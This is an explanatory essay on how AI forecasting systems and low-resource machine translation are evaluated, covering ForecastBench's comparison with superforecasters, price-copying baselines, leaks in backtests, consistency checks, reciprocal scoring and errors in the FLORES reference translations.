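Leaderboards avoid some of these problems, because every entrant makes forecasts and nobody has to find a trading partner. The most prominent is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date, are made by filling templates with public statistics. Its market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and more often concern one-off events.

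In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no earlier system had done.

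"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally accurate". Cassi's *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time. But a small sample also produces large *p*-values, and over ten questions almost any two forecasters are indistinguishable. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that it expects to become less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

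Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to this frozen comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argues that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their predictions, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their views. It adds that experiments have found teams more accurate than individuals. It also thinks some of the market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. These are good reasons not to conclude that AI has matched the best human forecasters can do, but weaker reasons to doubt that it has matched what these superforecasters did in 2024.

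One of Good Judgment's objections is that a model could reach a respectable score by copying the market price. For market questions, ForecastBench gives models the price from the day it compiled the question set. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

### The score for copying the price

How respectable would that score be? Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked it out from ForecastBench's public code and data. The author writes under a pseudonym but has published the code behind the analysis. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of market questions by comparing each forecaster's squared error with that of the market:

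adjusted score = average of (forecaster's squared error − market's squared error)

A negative score means that the forecaster did better than the market. ForecastBench then converts it to an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*))

Here *C* is the market's own average squared error over all the questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Adding *C* gives 0.0596, whose square root is 0.244, so their index was 75.6. The same formula gives the index for someone who copies the price, which Dominus calls the copier line:

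| Forecaster or strategy | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Copying the displayed price therefore closes about four-fifths of the gap between coin-flipping and the superforecasters. ForecastBench's own models gained about 16 points from seeing the price, but they would have done better by repeating it unchanged. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

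The index can mislead anyone who compares scores from different dates. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus attributes the drop to *C*, which had risen by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. The change in *C* does not affect how forecasters rank on any one day.

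Dominus then tested whether any entries had beaten the market by more than chance would explain. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, a program resampled the questions 2,000 times to measure how much the score depended on which ones were included. Because some of so many entries would look good by luck, Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. The results showed that 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

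Dominus describes the 442 systems as losing to the price ForecastBench gave them, but the adjusted score compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, and the displayed price was ten days older. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A system that copied the displayed price would therefore look 0.0076 worse than the market and could be counted among the 442 even though it matched the price it was given. (Entrants that searched the web may have seen a newer price.) Dominus's separate count from the published leaderboard is a better test because it compares entries with a copy of the displayed price. In that count, 204 of 273 entries, or 75%, scored no higher than the copy would have. Most systems on the leaderboard added nothing measurable to the price, but the figure of 442 out of 527 is probably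 too high.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before any correction. With the correction, a single winner among 527 entries would have needed a value below about 0.0001. The smallest possible value with 2,000 resamples is 0.0005, so no entry could have been the only winner. Dominus thinks it fair to judge these two without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute had chosen as its human benchmark, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard.

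This is consistent with the parity finding because the two tests use different baselines. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. These differ by less than 0.005, and each is uncertain by about ±0.017. Both were slightly ahead of the market, but their leads were too small to distinguish from chance after correcting for 527 tests. An AI can therefore match superforecasters without demonstrably beating the market price, and on these questions it could come close to matching them by copying that price.

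An AI can match market prices almost perfectly without copying them, since two good forecasters with the same news should often agree. Its stated reasons give a little more evidence of whether it copied. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards and found it as accurate as the market. According to the AI's explanation for one 2026 meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat both the AI and the market in September 2025, when they stayed at 100% for a rate cut while the AI was below 90% at one point. But the Fed meets only eight times a year, so the comparison covers little more than a dozen decisions.

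### When the test is about the past

ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet. As Epoch AI notes, this removes the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. But developers have to wait for the results, so many use *backtests* instead. They ask a system about past events and try to hide from it everything that happened after some past date.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways a backtest can leak the answers. The first is the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer put this question to an AI in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be confirmed by 2025 was no. An AI that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health.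 In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had settled early in a way that gave the answer away. In another, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons.

Search engines are a second source of leaks. Developers usually let the system search for news but restrict the results to pages from before the chosen date. Paleka and colleagues found a page that the search engine dated January 2024, although it mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Later events also affect how search engines rank old pages, so the ranking can be a clue even if every page is dated accurately. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

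Developers also rely on the date when a model's training data supposedly ends. OpenAI gave October 2023 for one version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its data ended in November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. This could have been a good guess, since by October newspapers were discussing a visit.

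One check tests a model with no forecasting ability, a small language model from 2021 that had no access to later news. After training on questions that other researchers had generated from news articles, it scored up to 80% on questions with four possible answers, where guessing gets 25%. It could hardly have been predicting the news, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gets 50%, the same kind of model scored only 55% and 59%.

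Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date, and leaving a few months between the end of a model's training data and the first event it is asked to predict. Both remedies reduce the number of usable questions. Paleka and colleagues argue that published results are hard to trust while leaks remain possible, but they do not claim that leaks account for any particular result.

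### Adding information to a good price

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the AI lab of the investment firm Bridgewater, reports one of the more careful backtests and offers a useful way to tell a copier from a forecaster. In the system, ten agents search the news and make forecasts separately. A supervising agent looks up facts they disagree on, and a formula then moves the probability away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

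On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.075, against 0.074 for the superforecasters and 0.097 for the market. It could see the market price in that test. Without the price it scored 0.085, which is still better than the market, so it was not merely copying. Alur and colleagues then built a harder test from 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, asking about each at five different dates:

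| Forecast | Brier score on the harder markets |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Price and AIA Forecaster combined | 0.106 |

Here the market beat the AI overall, even though some of the prices may have come from fairly small markets. Alur and colleagues call these markets liquid, meaning that people can trade in quantity without moving the price much, but they required only 5,000 contracts to have been traded. If each contract pays $1, that can mean as little as $5,000 in stakes, less than the median in Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data.

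The last row is the most informative. The best combination gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market price and one-third to the AI's forecast. If the market puts an event at 60% and the AI at 80%, the combined forecast is about 67%. A system that only copied the price could not improve on it, so the AI was adding something the price did not contain. An evaluator can run this test even when the AI is less accurate than the market. The result may matter more to a buyer than whether the AI beats the market, since the price is usually free to look up.

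Leaked answers would improve the combination too. Alur and colleagues had another model search for signs of leaks and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. The model had caught 16 of 25 real leaks and raised 65 false alarms. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from the future. When they replaced the AI's forecast with 50% on every ForecastBench question with five or more warnings, the AI's Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They call this the worst case, but it doesn't account for leaks the model missed.

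A live test avoids the problem. In August 2025 the system forecast open markets without seeing their prices, and 64 of these closed within days. It scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111 (lower is better), a difference too small to mean much with so few markets. Without news search it scored 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

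Live tournaments deal with both the leaks and the frozen human scores, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus runs a regular series, FutureEval, in which AI forecasting bots compete with professional forecasters whom it calls Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten Pros with a team made up of the top ten bots. The score is in points per question, and zero would mean that the two sides did equally well:

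| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' summer lead was too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's report that the Pros led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which no longer holds. The best Pros may still be ahead, since four of the ten beat every bot. But Pros held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the claim that bots have caught up is true only of the best ones.

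Rankings of individual bots deserve more caution, because gambling can improve a contestant's chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin that decides whether a series of flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each flip and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler who always answers two-thirds will average 0.22 if the hidden coin favours heads and 0.33 if it does not. The gambler's expected score is therefore worse, at 0.28, but in a long series the gambler will beat the honest forecaster about half the time. In a real contest, an election can have the same effect as the hidden coin, because it affects the answers to many other questions. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues do not know whether AI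 systems do the same, and suggest scoring them over several separate periods.

A bot's results can vary from one season to the next. Preseen, the company that made the Kalshi claim, entered a bot in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, and it came third in spring 2026. Partway through the summer contest, it was in fortieth place, according to Astral Codex Ten. Other bots were doing better, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported five in the top ten in August. (De Neufville has been working with Preseen.) Neither of Preseen's placings is strong evidence of how good its system is. There is better evidence that the best bots as a group are steadily improving, at least on the short-term questions in these contests, but this does not establish skill on questions that have no market price and no early answer.

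## How can a forecast be judged with no market and no early outcome?

A group of Silicon Valley philanthropists recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. In the July essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI how likely it was that the rate of these infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, after a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

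The forecast may be hard to judge even in 2040. FutureSearch's AI warned that the US does not routinely count colds across the whole population, and that the pandemic had distorted the figures for the starting years. One outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose a rival forecaster gives a 30% chance that infections will halve, and they do not. The rival gave that outcome a 70% chance and FutureSearch's AI gave it 93%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3 in FutureSearch's favour.

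The agreement between the three forecasts is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters may have read the same articles and made the same mistake. An evaluator could learn more by asking about earlier steps. The AI explained its low figure by listing things that all had to go right: treatments that work against more than 200 viruses, successful trials, official approval and widespread use. An evaluator could ask, for example, whether a preventive nasal spray will enter final-stage trials by 2030, and would have the answer ten years sooner. A forecaster who gets several such questions badly wrong loses credibility on the main one, although a forecaster could get every early step right and still misjudge how many people will use the spray.

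### Checking whether the answers fit together

Another option is to ask related questions now and see whether the answers contradict one another. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed such *consistency checks* for AI forecasts in 2023, and found that GPT-4 often broke simple rules of probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated the process and extended it to ten rules. A language model takes a question and writes others logically related to it. A second query discards any that lack the intended relation. The program then puts each question to the forecaster separately and measures how far the answers break the rule.

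If a forecaster gives a 7% chance that infections will halve by 2040, for example, four of the rules limit what else it can say:

| Related question | What a consistent forecaster must answer |
|---|---|
| Will infections fail to halve by 2040? | 93% |
| Will infections fall by at least 50% by 2040? | 7%, because it is the same question |
| Will infections fall by at least 25% by 2040? | 7% or more, because halving implies it |
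| Will infections halve if regulators approve a preventive spray by 2035, and if they do not? | Two numbers that average 7%, weighted by the chance of approval |

A fifth rule relates the chances of two events to the chance that both happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a preventive spray is approved by 2035, a 10% chance that infections halve by 2040 if it is approved, and a 6% chance that both happen. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the first two imply that the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%, not the stated 6%.

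If the forecaster had to trade at these prices, anyone could make a certain profit. Suppose each contract pays $1 if its event happens, and the contract on "B if A" refunds its price if A does not happen. A trader sells 100 contracts on both events at 6 cents, which brings in $6. The trader also buys 100 contracts on "B if A" at 10 cents and ten contracts on A at 30 cents, which cost $13. The net cost is $7, and the trader gets back $10 in every case:

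| Outcome | 100 contracts on "B if A" | 10 contracts on A | 100 contracts sold on both | Profit after the $7 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray approved, infections halve | +$100 | +$10 | −$100 | $3 |
| Spray approved, infections do not halve | $0 | +$10 | $0 | $3 |
| Spray not approved | +$10 (refund) | $0 | $0 | $3 |

The profit is the difference between 6% and 3%, multiplied by 100 contracts. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to stock market forecasts.

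A trader who faced fixed prices could repeat these bets forever, so even a tiny inconsistency would be worth an unlimited amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that prices move as the trader buys and sells, and they score an inconsistency by the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For this rule, let *x* be the chance of both events that the first two answers imply, and *y* the chance that the forecaster states:

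violation = −2 ln(√(*xy*) + √((1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)))

The violation is zero when *x* and *y* are equal. A forecaster fails a check at 0.01, which is about the score for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The spray example scores 0.005 and would pass, even though the stated 6% is double what it should be. Some tolerance is sensible because a model's answers vary a little each time, but this threshold can miss large relative errors on unlikely events.

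### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a program had written from news articles. The events happened after the models' training data ended but before the study. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's consistency violations, which anyone can measure without knowing the outcomes, and its Brier score.

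| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A, B if A, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A, B, and at least one of them | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of violations, which allows for random noise in the answers, had combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam, a cruder guide, also correlated with their Brier scores, though less strongly (0.55 and 0.38), so part of the relationship is that better models do better at most things. The study compared only 14 forecasters on one set of questions and 12 on the other, and several were the same model with different instructions. The rule from the spray example did well on both sets, so its 0.92 is probably not just the best of ten results by chance.

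Those models date from 2024. In August 2026 de Neufville wrote that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but a model can know this rule and still break it. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a search engine and asked it separately about events and their opposites. The sum of the two probabilities missed 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). GPT-5.1 was a year old by then, so newer systems may do better. Training a model to forecast seems to help a little. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training cut a small model's consistency violations by 15% on questions that run as far as 2028, although the model became worse at handling opposites.

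### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites, paraphrases and weighted averages. It fails the spray check, because it should give both events together a 25% chance, which is half of 50%. But a forecaster with false beliefs can pass every check if those beliefs are consistent. It might give spray approval a 90% chance, a halving of infections an 80% chance if approval comes, and both together 72%. Those answers are consistent because 80% of 90% is 72%, but they would be badly wrong if no spray works against most cold viruses.

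Removing contradictions does not reliably improve accuracy either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the answers of one model, GPT-4o-mini, to make them consistent. The answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other rules, nor reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues explain why with an election example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one forecast must be wrong, because anyone who wins by five points has also won by one. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the right answers were 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it wrong.

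The same thing happened on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. Two methods removed every inconsistency, but moving the answers to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while having a language model reconcile them without special training made it 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues' own method, which trains a model to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers, left some inconsistencies but improved the score by 9.3%.

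Failing a consistency check is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. Passing will also mean less as developers train their systems to be consistent, so evaluators should write kinds of checks that the developer has not used.

### Predicting what skilled people would say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a different substitute for the outcome. Organisers recruit forecasters with good track records and divide them into two groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to look hard for the truth has a reason to do the same.

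The reasoning is fragile because forecasters can also win by giving any answer they all expect each other to give. In Karger and colleagues' example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all work hard and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all do nothing and say zero. If everyone knows that one of them will always work hard, the others have to work hard too, provided that careful research leads everyone to the same number.

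The researchers tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about events such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices on a date less than four weeks away. They assigned people at random to different rules for winning $100, and also recruited 17 superforecasters. Errors in the table are on a standardised scale, and lower is better:

| Group | How to win the prize | Median error |
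|---|---|---|
| 433 participants | Random draw | −0.34 |
| 423 participants | Be closest to the outcome | −0.53 |
| 428 participants | Be closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| 17 superforecasters | Be closest to the outcome | −0.87 |

Rewarding people for matching experts worked about as well as rewarding them for being right (*p* = 0.40), and clearly better than a random draw. It did slightly worse on a second measure that also scored the ranges people gave (*p* = 0.03). This is good evidence that the prize encourages effort, but weaker evidence about forecasts for 2040, because the superforecasters were likely to be roughly right about oil prices a few weeks ahead.

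Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for repeating an error that the experts share. Suppose the true chance of halving infections is 30%, but the expert panel's median is 7%. A forecaster who works out the right answer and reports it is 23 points from the median, and so scores worse than one who repeats the conventional view. Manheim's imaginary system that detects cancers no radiologist can see faces much the same problem. Using two groups of copies of one AI model would be worse still, because the groups could match each other without doing any research.

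Karger and colleagues offer remedies for some of these problems. Anonymous teams make it harder for friends to collude. Large teams reduce the temptation to ignore information that others may have missed. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Their answer to shared bias is that superforecasters have been well calibrated on a broad range of past questions, but this helps only if their skill carries over to the new question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for forecasting threats to human survival, but acknowledge that the gains might be limited to horizons of one to five years.

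### From "what will happen?" to "what would happen if?"

Alexander did not trust the AI forecasters on every question. When he asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's AI gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and remained hopeful, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved reliable. He may be right, but anyone who dislikes a forecast would like to believe this, so it helps to have evidence about which kinds of question are different.

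Conditional forecasts, which ask how likely an event is if some other event happens first, seem to be one kind of forecast with no market and no early outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. They planned to have a better measurement within a few months.

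*Causal* forecasts are harder to verify, and they are often what people actually want. Karger and colleagues use the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to order masks when an outbreak is severe, so a forecaster may correctly expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even while believing that mandates save lives. Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely, and that governments mandate masks in 80% of severe outbreaks and 20% of mild ones:

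| | Deaths in a severe outbreak | Deaths in a mild outbreak | Correct conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 450,000 | 90,000 | 378,000 |
| No mandate | 500,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 |

The mandate reduces deaths by 10% in either kind of outbreak, but the conditional forecast of deaths is more than twice as high with a mandate as without one. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that the government imposes the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Another approach is to condition on background facts too, such as the severity of the outbreak. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. Alexander says at least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

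Forecasting is difficult to study because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game and play on from the same position many times. They can answer an ordinary forecasting question by counting how often a particular player wins. For a conditional question, they can count only the games in which, for example, that player went to war. For a causal one, they can reload the saved position, make the player declare war, and compare the results.

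Alexander describes the method but gives no results. He thinks the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and in the real world. But fixed rules determine what can affect what in a game, whereas a forecaster of real policies has to work out which background facts matter. An AI that confuses conditional and causal questions even in *Freeciv* should not be trusted with them elsewhere, but one that succeeds there may still fail to predict the effects of a mask mandate.

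People already use AI for questions of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly AI forecasts of catastrophes, including how the risks change if AI advances faster or slower than expected. It cites the models' results on ForecastBench as a reason to take the forecasts seriously, but those results are for ordinary questions. A world with faster AI progress might also have more investment or weaker regulation, so the difference between two conditional forecasts would not by itself show a government what slowing AI down would achieve.

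### Finance, and the progress of AI itself

Skill also varies by subject. Preseen's bot beat every human in Metaculus's Market Pulse contest, which has only financial questions. The result of one contest may depend heavily on luck, as the bot's uneven results in the general Metaculus Cup suggest, but Alexander tentatively judged in July that the best bots were very slightly ahead of the best humans in finance and very slightly behind elsewhere. Finance has plentiful data and quick feedback, so success there is weak evidence of skill on slow-moving questions such as the future of the common cold.

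Good general forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and six were still unsolved. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

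An event with a true probability of 5% happens one time in twenty, and people tend to quote the most embarrassing misses, so a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

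Other collections of forecasts give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only the Olympiad gold had come true. But it deliberately records the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that popular extrapolations overstated the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, by a factor of 33 for work inside OpenAI and 41 for work inside Google. Everyday company work is messier than a mathematics problem, so forecasters could have been too cautious about the Olympiad and too bold about office tasks.

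Several misses about AI may also have one cause, since faster progress than expected would make many forecasts wrong together. Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not think AI forecasts have a special problem. But he says that top forecasters have underestimated progress every year, and a good forecaster should have begun to correct for that. Conversely, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who were good at predicting AI's technical progress have been much worse at predicting politics and culture. For example, the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, but most of the political ones did not.

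This also matters for the common cold. FutureSearch's AI called halving infections an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so its 7% forecast depends partly on the probability it assigns to such acceleration. A consistency check could reveal that probability. Suppose the AI gave a 20% chance of halving infections with the acceleration and 4% without it. Its overall forecast would be 7% only if it put the chance of acceleration at about 19%. An evaluator could compare that number with forecasts from people with a good record on AI progress, without waiting until 2040.

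## How do you grade a translation in a language few people read?

Unlike a forecast, a translation can't be checked against a later event, and most sentences have too many correct translations for an answer key to list. Researchers usually measure how closely a system's output matches a *reference*, a trusted human translation. They can also use a neural network trained to imitate human graders, or ask people who read both languages. All of these methods are weaker in a *low-resource language*, one with little digital text and few translated examples for a model to learn from.

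### Counting matching letters

The usual scores for such languages are *chrF* and its variant chrF++. To compute chrF, a program lists every run of one to six consecutive characters in the system's translation, ignoring spaces, and looks for matches in the reference. Precision, *P*, is the share of the translation's runs that match. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's runs that match. The program averages each over the six lengths and combines them:

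chrF = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Identical texts score 100. Recall has more weight, so leaving words out costs more than adding them.

Suppose the reference is "the dog ate the fish". One system writes "the fish ate the dog" and another writes "a dog has eaten a fish":

| Length of run | "the fish ate the dog": *P* and *R* | "a dog has eaten a fish": *P* | "a dog has eaten a fish": *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
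| 1 | 16 of 16 | 12 of 17 | 12 of 16 |
| 2 | 14 of 15 | 7 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| 3 | 12 of 14 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 14 |
| 4 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 13 |
| 5 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 12 |
| 6 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 11 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The first translation scores 75 although it reverses the meaning, and the second scores 26 although it is nearly right. Many researchers prefer chrF++, which also counts matching words and pairs of words, and so partly accounts for word order. In this example it widens the gap, with scores of 78 and 24. I chose a very short sentence to make the problem easy to see.

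Such accidents partly cancel out over hundreds of longer sentences, but wording alone can still produce a gap of a few points between two systems.

### When the reference is wrong

Many of the reference translations for low-resource languages come from FLORES, a set of English sentences from Wikinews and similar sites that professionals translated into 101 languages and later into more than 200. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), a translation needed a quality score above 90% to be included. Native speakers have since checked some of the translations. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public sentences in four languages. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) had one native speaker of each of four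 other languages check the first 50 sentences.

| Language | Sentences reviewed | Share with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa, development set | 997 | 63% |
| Hausa, test set | 1,012 | 7% |
| Northern Sotho | 2,009 | 6% |
| Xitsonga, test set | 1,012 | 8% |
| isiZulu | 2,009 | 21% |
| Japanese | 50 | 32% |
| Asante Twi | 50 | 46% |
| South Azerbaijani | 50 | 76% |
| Jinghpaw | 50 | 98% |

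The two groups applied different rules, and the errors varied in seriousness. Most of the flawed South Azerbaijani sentences had spelling errors, often a missing invisible character that separates letters. The errors in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, were much worse, and the reviewer judged 13 of the 50 sentences unfit for use. One sentence about police asking protesters to return to the pavement was translated as people being told to organise the houses that blocked the way. Correcting the Jinghpaw set took about three word edits for every four words.

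Taguchi and colleagues also calculated quality scores, and all four languages fell below 90%. That comparison is less reliable, because they could not find a detailed definition of the original score and had to devise their own. Under a second formula, Asante Twi reached 94%. Each language had only one reviewer, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that a machine produced many of the Hausa references. Few sentences matched Google Translate exactly, but several wrong word choices did. For example, the organisation name "Planned Parenthood" became the Hausa words for "planned" and "parents". If a machine did write the references, a system that makes the same mistakes will outscore one that avoids them.

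Changing the test set can reverse a ranking. Taguchi and colleagues took NLLB, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, and trained a copy further on Jinghpaw narratives, dictionary examples and filtered web text. Translating from English, the original model scored 36 on FLORES and 26 on a separate set of narratives (chrF++), while the retrained copy scored 25 on FLORES and 36 on the narratives. Some of the gain probably came from the training and test narratives belonging to the same collection. But the copy also improved on textbook dialogues, from 43 to 48, so a developer who looked only at FLORES might have rejected the more useful system.

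New references can also have problems. Translators made references for Mozambican languages from the Portuguese version of FLORES, and *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) warns that errors in the Portuguese may carry over. Volunteers who translated sentences into Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy, used accents inconsistently, according to *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026). Where spelling varies this much, a good translation can lose points because its spelling differs from that of a good reference.

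### Graders who know the language

Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings, and are meant to score meaning rather than spelling. For well-resourced languages, their scores agree with human judgments better than chrF does. But they cannot be expected to score translations reliably in a language that hardly appears in their training data. In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) plans to report COMET scores for two Namibian languages with a warning that the metric's training data contained neither.

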